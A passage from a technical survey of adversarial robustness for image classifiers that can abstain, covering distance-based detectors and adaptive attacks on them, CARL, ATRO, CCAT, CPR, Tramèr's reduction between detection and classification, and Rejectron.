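with the sum running over the wrong classes j. It pulls an example towards its own class and pushes it at least λ away from every other.

On MNIST, the network reached 99.22% accuracy without abstaining, compared with 99.06% for the same features with a conventional last layer. Habib Zadeh and colleagues set T so that accuracy on unaltered digits was 98% or 95%, and ran standard attacks on 100 test digits, aiming at each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The table shows the average number of targets, out of nine, that the attacks reached per digit. Rows marked "noise" are for networks trained on images with added random noise.

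| | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 1.8 | 1.03 |
| Conventional network, noise | 2.18 | 1.16 |
| Deep RBF, 98% | 0.79 | 3.93 |
| Deep RBF, 98%, noise | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Deep RBF, 95% | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Deep RBF, 95%, noise | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The distance layer alone did not protect against the iterative attack. The attack reached nearly four times as many targets as it did on the conventional network, although it needed larger changes to the input. The low figures in the last row came from combining the distance layer with noise and a strict threshold. Noise made the conventional network slightly easier to fool, so it seems to help only when the classifier can abstain.

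Habib Zadeh and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for their defence. The untargeted attacks only lowered the score of the correct class and mostly ended in rejected regions, so their low success rates are weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who knows the rejection rule. A targeted attack with a stronger optimiser, L-BFGS, is a better test because it moves inputs towards the clusters that the network accepts. It could often reach its target, but on MNIST, the only dataset in the study, it had to change the digits more. With noise and the 98% threshold, the typical change was 0.116 per pixel, compared with 0.075 for the conventional network trained with noise, and some of the results had begun to look like the target digit.

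In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) directly trained a network to be uncertain about images from outside its dataset, much as ACET trains low confidence on noise. A Prior Network outputs a probability distribution over possible class probabilities. Malinin and Gales trained this distribution to be narrow for CIFAR-10 images and flat for outside images, which they took from CIFAR-100. The network rejects an input if the distribution is too spread out. They also trained one version to be uncertain about images altered with the fast gradient sign method.

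Malinin and Gales counted an attack as successful only if it changed the answer and also escaped detection. They set the detection threshold so that the attack's success rate equalled the share of genuine images rejected. Iterative attacks that were not designed to evade the detector succeeded more than 90% of the time against an ordinary network and up to 80% of the time against the basic Prior Network. Against the version trained on altered images, they succeeded at most 15% of the time, so that network also rejected 15% of genuine images. To learn to be uncertain off the manifold, the network evidently needed training examples from there as well as unrelated photographs.

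In another test, the attacker knew about the detector and tried to swap the two most likely classes while leaving the uncertainty unchanged. With changes of up to 40 brightness levels, five times the usual limit, this attack produced the chosen class almost every time on an ordinary network. On the two Prior Networks, it did so 45% and 40% of the time, and only after many more steps. Malinin and Gales call for tests with stronger attacks of this kind.

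### Distance-based detectors on current vision models

The usual distance-based detector in recent comparisons fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance of an input's features z from the nearest class,

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average for class c and Σ describes how the features vary together. A step in a direction in which the features hardly vary counts as a long one. For a normal distribution, a large distance is the same thing as a low density, so this is also a form of density-based detection.

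*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares this detector with the paper's own on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer architecture that divides an image into patches. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of adversarial inputs that a detector flags with the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial. The Square attack uses only queries to the classifier, and the AdvAD and BSR attacks date from 2024.

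| Attack | Mahalanobis, ResNet-18 | Mahalanobis, ViT | New detector, ResNet-18 | New detector, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Square | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| AdvAD | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| BSR | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

If half of the inputs are adversarial, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67. The Mahalanobis detector was therefore practically useless on the transformer, and also on the ResNet against the newer attacks. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also tested the detector on medical images, using two convolutional networks and a transformer. It was less accurate and raised more false alarms than a method that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the prediction changes.

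In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) adapted an attack to evade a detector. As in the work of Nie and colleagues, the original attack changed CIFAR-10 images beyond recognition while the network, a ResNet-18, kept giving the original label. A Mahalanobis detector with a 5% false alarm rate flagged all of these images, whereas confidence-based detectors flagged none. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance, with a small weight, to the quantity that the attack minimised. Detection fell to 0%, while the attack still succeeded every time and changed the images as much as before. The same images also evaded a detector fitted to separate data, so the attacker did not need to know the detector's exact parameters. On a small transformer, the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 43% to 50% of the images even before Borji adapted the attack.

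This attack is easier than an ordinary one because the features only have to stay near the original class instead of reaching another. But it shows that a large change in pixels can leave an image's features typical of its class. The altered images were a Euclidean distance of about 12 from the originals, seven times the usual limit, and their features still passed as those of ordinary class members.

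Two recent studies report better results against adaptive attacks. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) detects anomalies by comparing an image's features, taken from large pretrained models that are left unchanged, with a stored collection of normal examples. Nearest-neighbour search gives an attacker no convenient gradient, so the study trained a small network to approximate the distances and attacked through that network. Its defence recovered much of the lost robustness and remained effective under adaptive attacks, with performance on unaltered images within about 3 points of the original. However, an attack through an approximation can be weaker than one on the true distances, and the study tested anomaly detection rather than object classification.

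The detector of Kaul and colleagues has the best results among these tests of image classifiers. It rounds each pixel value up or down to a prime number, according to a secret key with one bit per pixel. With two decimal places, for example, 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41, because 37 and 41 are the primes on either side of 38. The detector then finds an input's neighbours by its features and again by its rounded pixels, and compares the distances and class labels in the two neighbourhoods. An adversarial image moves towards a wrong class in the feature space, but its neighbourhood among the rounded images changes much less. The detector uses an SVM trained to recognise this mismatch.

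When an attacker who knew the design but not the key tried to keep the two neighbourhoods consistent, the detector still caught 84% to 90% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and KMNIST, compared with about 98% of ordinary gradient attacks on CIFAR-10. Kaul and colleagues also prove that the two neighbourhoods must differ measurably for adversarial images, but the proof depends on assumptions about how the network responds to small changes. They did not test an attacker who has the key, as a white-box attacker, who knows the whole system, would.

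## Abstaining when the attacker's changes are limited

Distance-based rejection fails when an attacker can give an altered image ordinary features. If a perturbation budget limits each change to at most ε, a classifier needs protection only within ε of genuine inputs. It can instead abstain on inputs in that region that an attacker might have pushed across the decision boundary.

### Robust error with abstention

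Rejecting an altered input stops the attack, but rejecting an unaltered one leaves an honest user without an answer. The measure that Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses for abstaining classifiers therefore treats the two differently. The robust error with abstention is the share of inputs x, with true class y, for which

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x + δ) is neither y nor "abstain" for some ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

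Abstaining on the unaltered input x counts as an error, because the classifier has not given the correct label y, but abstaining on an altered input x + δ does not. A classifier that rejects every input therefore has an error of 100%.

Suppose inputs lie on a line, with one clean point of class A at 0 and one of class B at 1. A classifier that has its boundary at 0.5 and cannot abstain tolerates changes below 0.5. If it instead rejects every input within w of the boundary, the attacker has to move the point at 0 past 0.5 + w to get it accepted as B, so the classifier tolerates changes below 0.5 + w. The width w has to stay below 0.5, or the classifier would reject the clean points too. As w approaches 0.5, the tolerated change approaches 1, twice the limit without abstaining. No rule can do better, because a change of 1 turns one clean point into the other.

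This classifier would still accept an input at 100, far from its training data. That does no harm here, because the attacker's changes are too limited to produce such an input.

### Abstaining near the boundary, and CARL

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, analysed this rule for any classifier and any data. They call an input's distance from the decision boundary its margin, and give the margin a minus sign if the classifier gets the input wrong. Let F(t) be the share of inputs with a margin below t. If the classifier rejects everything within w of the boundary, then

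error on unaltered inputs = F(w),
share of inputs that an attacker can get accepted and misclassified ≤ F(ε − w).

The equation holds because the classifier errs or abstains on exactly the inputs with a margin below w. The inequality holds because moving an input changes its margin by at most the distance moved. An accepted error has a margin below −w, so the input it came from had a margin below ε − w. On the line, both margins are 0.5, and both shares are zero as long as w < 0.5 and ε < 0.5 + w.

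Nobody can compute the margin of a deep network exactly. Laidlaw and Feizi instead attack each incoming input with a budget of w and abstain if the attack changes the answer. This is slow, and w is the same everywhere. Their alternative, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains one network with an extra class a for "abstain". For each training example it minimises

−log p_y(x) + λ · ℓ(x̃), with ℓ(x̃) = (−log p_y(x̃)) · (−log p_a(x̃)),

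plus a penalty on steep scores. Here x̃ is an altered version of x that an attack has chosen to be both wrong and accepted. The product is small if either the true class or the abstain class has a probability near 1, so the network can learn whichever is easier. A variant uses −log(p_y(x̃) + p_a(x̃)) instead.

The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Both methods use adversarial training.

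| | Correct | Rejected | Wrong | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 77.1 | 0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Boundary rule, w = 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| Boundary rule, w = 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4 | 34.3 | 1.3 | 28.2 |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 |

Either method can make successful attacks rare, but only by rejecting nearly half of all ordinary photographs. CARL's advantage is small on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it more than halved the attacks' success rate at the same error rate on unaltered digits. CARL also needs only one pass through the network per input.

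CARL is hard to attack reliably, so its figures are less certain. For one network trained with the variant, the best of six attacks succeeded on 30.1% of the images, but at least one of the six succeeded on 35.8%, and additional attacks might have raised that figure further.

Both methods also rejected random noise, although neither was trained on it. With w = 4/255, the boundary rule rejected 94% of noise images, so most of these images lie within 4/255 of the adversarially trained network's boundary. The two CARL networks in the table rejected at least 99.9% of the noise images. Another CARL network, with a low weight on the abstention term, rejected none, so whether CARL extrapolates this way depends on its settings.

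### The trade-off theorem

In the table, the classifier gave fewer correct answers each time the rejected band widened. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that this holds for two classes, however the rejected region is chosen. If the decision boundary stays fixed and the rejected region grows, the error on unaltered inputs, which includes rejections, rises, while the share of altered inputs that the classifier accepts and misclassifies falls.

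The proof looks only at the added region. Unaltered inputs there that the classifier used to get right now count as errors. The increase is their total probability,

p₀ · ∫ f₀ + p₁ · ∫ f₁,

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the two classes, f₀ and f₁ are their densities, and each integral covers the part of the added region on that class's own side of the boundary. The fall in the other error has the same form, with the densities of altered inputs over the parts on the wrong side.

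The increase is positive only if the added region contains unaltered data. On the line, widening w from 0 to 0.4 causes no increase, because there are no unaltered points between 0.1 and 0.9. Abstaining in a region with almost no unaltered data therefore causes almost no increase. The trade-off arises where unaltered inputs lie close to the boundary, as a large share of the photographs do for the CIFAR-10 network in the table.

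The theorem compares only classifiers with the same boundary, so retraining could still reduce both errors, as CARL did slightly. The theorem also assumes a fixed distribution of altered inputs. Even if the attacker adapts, enlarging the rejected region doesn't help them, because any input that gets past the larger region would also have got past the smaller one.

For one-dimensional inputs, Al Makdah and colleagues also give a condition for the best rejected region at a given level of error on unaltered inputs. Moving any of the region's edges outwards must reduce successful attacks by the same amount per additional error on those inputs.

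### A fixed cost for every rejection

Another way to prevent excessive abstention is to penalise it. *ATRO* (adversarial training with a rejection option; Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) gives a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining, whether or not an attacker has altered the input. With two classes, c has to be below 1/2, because a random guess has an average penalty of 1/2. The classifier has a score f(x) and a separate rejection score r(x), and it abstains when r(x) is zero or less. Training minimises the largest penalty an attacker can cause within the budget, including the penalty for abstaining, which the robust error with abstention ignores.

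Kato and colleagues trained networks to tell aeroplanes from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, with c = 0.3 and a training budget of 4/255. Under attack at 8/255, ATRO had an error of 16.7%, compared with 32.7% for a network with a rejection option but no adversarial training. On unaltered images, ATRO's error was 4.0% and the other network's was 3.8%.

Nearly all of this improvement must have come from adversarial training rather than abstention, because ATRO rejected only 3.8% of the attacked images, slightly fewer than the other network. If the test set kept the usual ten equally sized classes, a program that always answered "not an aeroplane" would have an error of 10% under any attack. A second version of ATRO, built on an existing network design for selective answering, rejected 28.3% of the attacked images and had an error of 46.8%. Without adversarial training, that design rejected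 49.3% and had an error of 67.7%.

The loss that ATRO minimises may also be the wrong one. The true loss takes only the values 0, c and 1, so gradient methods cannot minimise it directly, and Kato and colleagues replaced it with a convex upper bound. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani proved in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) that no convex loss of the usual kind is "calibrated" for linear classifiers in this setting, meaning that minimising the substitute loss need not minimise the true loss. Their theorem covers Euclidean attacks on classifiers that abstain when a single score is close to zero, so it does not strictly apply to ATRO, which uses a separate rejection score. They suggest two non-convex losses, which they tested on synthetic data.

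### Teaching confidence to fall along the attack

Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give a confident, correct answer everywhere within ε of a training image, but leaves the scores just outside unconstrained. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that high confidence should not be extrapolated, because there is no reason to be confident about arbitrary inputs, whereas equal confidence in all classes is reasonable almost anywhere. Their method, CCAT, therefore trains the network to become less confident as an image moves in the direction of an attack, in the hope that confidence stays low beyond ε.

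For each attacked training image, an attack looks for the change δ that makes the network most confident in some wrong class. The network then learns to give the true class a probability of

λ + (1 − λ)/K, with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)¹⁰,

and each of the other classes (1 − λ)/K. With ten classes, the target for the true class is 100% at δ = 0, 41% at a tenth of the budget and 10.1% at half the budget. The other half of each batch consists of unaltered images with their ordinary labels. In use, the classifier abstains when its highest confidence is below a threshold, which Stutz and colleagues set so that it accepts 99% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly.

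They compared CCAT with ordinary adversarial training under the same threshold rule. Both methods used only ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03 in training, close to the usual 8/255. The first four rows give the error rate, in percent, among images that can pass the threshold. The last row gives the share of noise images that an attack could push past it.

| | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
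|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.03 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Euclidean budget 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Noise images accepted | 86.3 | 0.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

Low confidence extended to noise on both SVHN and CIFAR-10, and largely to Euclidean attacks. For ℓ∞ changes twice the size used in training, it extended partly on SVHN and hardly at all on CIFAR-10.

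These error rates may be too low, because CCAT flattens the scores that an attack follows to find errors. On SVHN at the trained budget, the best single run of an attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, and 84 runs of seven attacks together produced 39.1%. For the ordinary network, the corresponding rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. Since the extra runs found so many new errors for CCAT, they probably still missed some.

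### When the cost of rejection depends on the size of the change

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that the robust error with abstention lets a classifier reject even the tiniest change without penalty. If a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over, and an attacker who only wants to cause disruption has succeeded. They therefore assign rejection a loss ℓ_rej(r), where r is the size of the change. The loss never rises with r, because a slightly changed input is usually easy to classify correctly and a heavily changed one may not be. The "step" loss is 1 for changes up to a fraction α₀ of the attacker's budget ε and 0 for larger ones. The "ramp" loss is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls gradually from 1 to 0 as r grows to ε.

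The total robust loss is the largest loss an attacker can cause within the budget, averaged over inputs. An accepted error has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of ℓ_rej(r). With α₀ = 0, only rejections of unaltered inputs add to the loss, and the total is the robust error with abstention. With α₀ = 1, every rejection within the budget counts as an error, so the total is the ordinary robust error. Because applications differ, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the total robust loss for the whole range of α₀. A weighted average of these values gives the total robust loss for any ℓ_rej that falls gradually from 1 to 0.

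On the line, a wider rejected band makes it easier for an attacker to force the classifier to abstain. A change of 0.5 − w is enough to do this, whereas an accepted error requires a change of more than 0.5 + w.

| Half-width w of the rejected band | Change that causes a rejection | Change that causes an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

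Chen and colleagues' theorem generalises the table for two classes. If a classifier rejects every input within w of its boundary, its loss with the step cost is at most its ordinary robust error without abstention at a budget of α₀ε + w or ε − w, whichever is larger. For some simple data distributions, no better bound is possible.

Their defence, CPR (consistent prediction-based rejection), applies the boundary rule to an adversarially trained network. For each input, a short gradient attack searches nearby for an input that gets a different answer, and the classifier abstains if the attack finds one. With w set to 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) on CIFAR-10, the classifier rejects about 5% of the unaltered images it would have got right. To test the defence, Chen and colleagues combined attacks designed to cause a rejection with attacks designed to find an input whose whole neighbourhood has the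 same wrong answer. The table shows the total robust loss in percent. Under "Free", the only rejections that add to the loss are those of unaltered images. Under "5%", rejecting a change of up to 5% of the budget counts as much as an error.

| | CIFAR-10, 8/255, free | CIFAR-10, 8/255, 5% | CIFAR-10, 16/255, free | MNIST, 0.4, free | MNIST, 0.4, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 50.0 | 50.1 | 89.5 | 100 | 100 |
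| CCAT | 72.3 | 100 | 91.2 | 24.5 | 99.4 |
| CPR | 43.3 | 43.3 | 82.9 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

CPR's gain on CIFAR-10 is modest, as the theory suggests. With w = 1.4/255, the boundary rule should make a network about as robust at 8/255 as it is at 6.6/255 without abstaining.

CCAT's loss rises sharply when rejections of slightly changed inputs are penalized. On MNIST, an attacker can make it reject 99.3% of the test digits with changes of at most 0.02. This is because CCAT is trained to lower its confidence to 41% when a change uses a tenth of the attacker's budget, which is below the acceptance threshold of about 60% that Stutz and colleagues used on SVHN.

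The stronger attacks also removed most of CCAT's apparent robustness beyond the trained budget, so its low confidence did not extend as far as it first seemed. On SVHN with a budget of 16/255, or 0.063, Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 94.5%, even though they did not penalize rejection of altered images. Stutz and colleagues had found 53.1% at 0.06. The two measures differ slightly because Chen and colleagues count rejected clean images as errors, but they also used a stricter threshold, which should have made errors rarer.

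### From a detector to a classifier

Abstention doubles the tolerated change on the line, and Tramèr proved that a factor of two is the most it can ever give, apart from computing time. From any detector, which here means a classifier that can abstain, one can build an ordinary classifier that always answers. Its robust error at ε/2 is at most the detector's robust error with abstention at ε. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the new classifier works as follows:

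- If the detector accepts x̂, give the detector's answer.
- If it rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and give the detector's answer for that one. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector makes no error at budget ε on a clean input x of class y. This means that it labels x as y, and that it either rejects or labels as y every other input within ε of x. An attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, it labels it y. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted input, because x is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different input x′, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x. Since the detector accepts x′, it must label it y. The new classifier is therefore correct on every attack of size up to ε/2 on x.

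On the line with w = 0.4, the detector accepts only inputs below 0.1 or above 0.9, and it withstands any change up to ε = 0.9. Suppose an attacker moves the point at 0 to 0.4. The detector rejects the moved point, and the classifier searches from −0.05 to 0.85. The only accepted inputs in that range are below 0.1, and the detector assigns them all to class A, the correct class.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. If a code can detect up to d errors in a message, any two valid messages differ in more than d places, so choosing the valid message nearest to the received one corrects up to d/2 errors.

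The new classifier is slow because it has to search for an accepted input in a ball of 3,072 dimensions, which for a deep network is a non-convex problem with no efficient general solution. But the construction needs no further training data and works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector abstains whenever the classifier gives a different answer somewhere within ε/2 of the input. This is Laidlaw and Feizi's boundary rule with w = ε/2, for which both of their limits equal F(ε/2). The detector rejects every unaltered input within ε/2 of the boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered inputs may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

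Limits that hold for every classifier, however slow, therefore also apply to detectors at twice the distance. One such limit is Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for data spread through the cube of possible images. Results showing only that a robust classifier is hard to compute do not apply to detectors in this way, because the reduction may take too long to run.

### Judging claims about detectors

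The reduction gives a quick way to test a published detector by comparing its claimed robust accuracy with that of the best ordinary classifiers at half the budget. Tramèr did this for 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For example, one detector's claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% for Euclidean changes of up to 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that budget, 1.45.

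The comparison doesn't refute such a claim, since a slow classifier might be much better than any fast one. Tramèr considers this unlikely because robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computing power. Classifiers trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but they make errors on new ones. The more likely explanation for such claims is that most of the detectors had never been tested against an adaptive attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and found that many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the defence.

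The original results for the Mahalanobis detector, for example, implied at least 81% robust accuracy with abstention at an ℓ∞ budget of 20/255, which would mean that a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 exists. The best classifier known at the time had 59%. The most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison has only 75.28%, even at the smaller budget of 8/255. When Stutz and colleagues attacked the detector on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, its error was 94.1%.

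Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed, so their reported robustness is not inflated. Their results closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice these budgets, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

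Vashagh and Razavi-Far published the most recent comparison, *Learning to Verify*, in November 2026. They attacked every detector through its own score. Their defence leaves a conventionally trained classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images altered to fool both networks. The system abstains if the verifier gives the classifier's answer too low a probability, with thresholds that reject about 5% of unaltered images. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that each detector accepted.

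| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| Verifier, Euclidean attack, 3.0 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 37.6 |
| Mahalanobis (simplified), ℓ∞ attack | 100 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Confidence threshold, ℓ∞ attack | 99.4 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

Two further ℓ∞ attacks that the verifier had not trained on did no better than the first, but on CIFAR-10 and SVHN the protection did not extend to changes limited by Euclidean distance. The verifier had to be trained against attacks on itself. In one CIFAR-10 run without this training, the share of accepted attacks rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. Another training step made the altered images produce internal activity more like the target class's. This improved accuracy on unaltered images but let slightly more attacks through.

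Nearly every attack fooled the unprotected classifier, so by a rough calculation the whole system has a robust error with abstention of about 60% on CIFAR-10, worse than the 43.3% for CPR in 2023 at the same budget. The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier, with 85.7% accuracy on unaltered images. The system's ability to detect attacks comes from that network's robustness, as expected from the reduction.

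### Detection and mitigation

Tramèr's result depends on a limit on the distance an attacker can move an input. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask a similar question about attackers and defenders with limited computing resources. They compare detection, where the defender recognises a malicious input and declines to answer, with mitigation, where the defender answers it correctly using far fewer resources than the original training took.

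Gluch and Goldwasser prove that, for classification, a defender can detect attacks if and only if it can mitigate them. This equivalence does not hold for generative tasks, in which an input can have many correct outputs. Under cryptographic assumptions, there are artificial generative tasks for which a defender can mitigate attacks, by giving good answers to malicious inputs, but cannot detect that the inputs are malicious.

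## Abstaining when test inputs can be anything

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that people often get banned images past detectors by making obvious changes, such as placing a large coloured rectangle over the picture. These changes exceed any small perturbation budget. Under such a budget, abstention can at most double the distance a classifier tolerates, which is little help against changes this large. If the attacker can submit any input, a classifier can still avoid errors by always abstaining, so the main question is how often it has to abstain on inputs from the training distribution.

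The theorems on this problem make an assumption about the labels instead of limiting how much the attacker can change an input. Most assume that some classifier in a known class, such as linear classifiers, labels every input correctly, including the attacker's.

### Answering only where all consistent classifiers agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the most cautious rule, which abstains unless all the classifiers in the class that fit the training examples give the input the same label. Since the correct classifier is one of them, the rule never makes an error, whatever the input.

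Suppose the class consists of thresholds on a line, so each classifier labels x positive if x ≥ t. If the largest negative training example is 3 and the smallest positive one is 7, every t with 3 < t ≤ 7 fits the data. All these classifiers label inputs up to 3 negative and inputs from 7 upwards positive. They disagree in between, so the rule abstains there.

The rule labels an input of 1,000,000 positive, although a distance-based rule would reject it. This label is safe only because every classifier in the class is a threshold. If the class also contained classifiers that switch back to negative at larger inputs, the rule would have to abstain on any input above the largest positive training example. How far the rule can safely extrapolate therefore depends on the choice of class.

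No other rule that guarantees zero errors can answer more inputs. If a rule answered an input on which two consistent classifiers disagree, the one it contradicted might be the correct one. For thresholds, the caution costs little on ordinary inputs. A new one falls into the gap only if it would be the largest negative or the smallest positive example in the enlarged set. After 1,000 training examples, the chance of this is at most 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. For any finite class of N classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the rule rejects at most a share

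(1/n) · (N · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

of ordinary inputs after n training examples. With 1,000 classifiers, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this is 0.7%.

There are infinitely many linear classifiers, but a program can easily check whether those that fit the training data agree on a new input. It adds the input to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and tests each time whether a flat boundary can separate the classes. It abstains if both sets are separable, which can happen often. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's worst case, the two classes lie on arcs that bulge towards each other. However many training points there are, a straight line can separate any new point from the rest of its class without misclassifying a training point, so the program abstains on every new input. It may abstain less often on real data. For a mixture of normal distributions, the share of inputs it abstains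 on shrinks as the training set grows.

*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extended the approach to classes that contain no perfect classifier. Under certain conditions, a learner can match the best classifier in the class on the inputs it accepts by abstaining in a region that shrinks as the training set grows. Doing this exactly is computationally hard, so the paper uses an approximation based on SVMs.

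### Inputs outside the subspace of the training data

The rule is especially restrictive when the training data lie in a subspace P of the input space, because it must then reject every input outside P, however close. Suppose the score w·x + b fits the training data, and let z be a nonzero vector perpendicular to P. Replacing w with w + cz changes no score in P, so the new classifier fits equally well for any number c. But at a point p + z, for p in P, the score changes by c‖z‖², so we can choose c to give the score either sign, even when z is very small.

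In the two-feature example, x₂ is zero throughout training, so the scores x₁ and x₁ − 2,000x₂ fit equally well. They give the point (1, 0.001) the values 1 and −1, so the rule abstains. For a linear classifier, this stops every attack that leaves the subspace containing the training data, but it also rejects every harmless input outside that subspace. A new camera that adds faint noise to each photograph could make the system useless.

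Ordinary training selects one of the classifiers that fit the training data. In a neural network, the selection can depend partly on the random initial weights, which training leaves unchanged in some directions. The cautious rule instead treats all the classifiers that fit as equally possible.

### Using a batch of unlabelled test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the number of rejections by allowing a few errors and looking at the test inputs before deciding which to reject. The learner first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. An attacker who knows the training data, h and the algorithm then takes n ordinary test inputs and replaces any number of them with inputs of their choice. The learner sees the resulting batch without labels and decides which inputs to classify with h and which to reject.

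Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes a permitted error rate ε and works as follows:

1. Choose a classifier h from the class that fits all the training examples. At first, accept every input.
2. Among the classifiers in the class that agree with h on every training example, find the classifier c that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.
3. If those inputs make up at most a share ε of the batch, stop and let h answer all accepted inputs.
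4. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2.

Each round before the last rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε such rounds. Step 2 needs only a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on a given dataset. The program gives it each training example n + 1 times with h's label, and each accepted test input once with the opposite of h's label. Disagreeing with h on a single training example then adds n + 1 errors, which is more than all the test inputs together can add, so the subroutine returns the required c.

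In the threshold example, let h have its threshold at 5, and let ε be 5%. A batch of 1,000 inputs contains 30 between 3 and 5, and 40 between 5 and 7. No consistent threshold disagrees with h on more than 40 of them, or 4% of the batch, so Rejectron answers all 1,000. At most 40 answers are wrong, because h errs only on inputs between 5 and the true threshold. The cautious rule would have rejected all 70 inputs between 3 and 7.

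Now suppose the attacker replaces 400 of the other inputs with copies of 4.9. A threshold just above 3 disagrees with h on 430 inputs, and Rejectron rejects them. Rejectron needs the batch to identify this part of the gap as important. If a classifier's rule for accepting inputs is fixed in advance, an attacker who finds a single error can submit it repeatedly, and the classifier will get every copy wrong.

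The batch also helps with inputs outside the subspace, but only when they are rare. If 40 inputs are outside the subspace and all consistent classifiers agree on the rest, Rejectron answers the whole batch. Suppose instead that 400 inputs have a slightly positive x₂, and h labels half of them positive. A classifier with a large negative weight on x₂ disagrees with h on the half that h labels positive, and one with a large positive weight disagrees on the other half. Rejectron therefore rejects all 400 in two rounds, whether an attacker or a new camera produced them.

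### What Rejectron guarantees

The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The correct classifier f agrees with h on the training data, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If the accepted inputs that h got wrong made up more than a share ε of the batch, f would disagree with h on those inputs, and Rejectron could not have stopped.

The limit on rejections depends on the VC dimension d of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because they cannot label the smaller of two inputs positive and the larger one negative. Linear classifiers with k features and a constant term have a VC dimension of k + 1.

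Rejectron never rejects a training example. If the class is not too flexible, a region that a few of its classifiers define and that contains all n training examples will contain most other ordinary inputs too. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the share of the original n test inputs that Rejectron would reject is at most

(1/n) · [ (2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ) ].

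This holds whatever the attacker puts in their place. Allowing fewer errors means more rejections. The same limit applies to both when ε is

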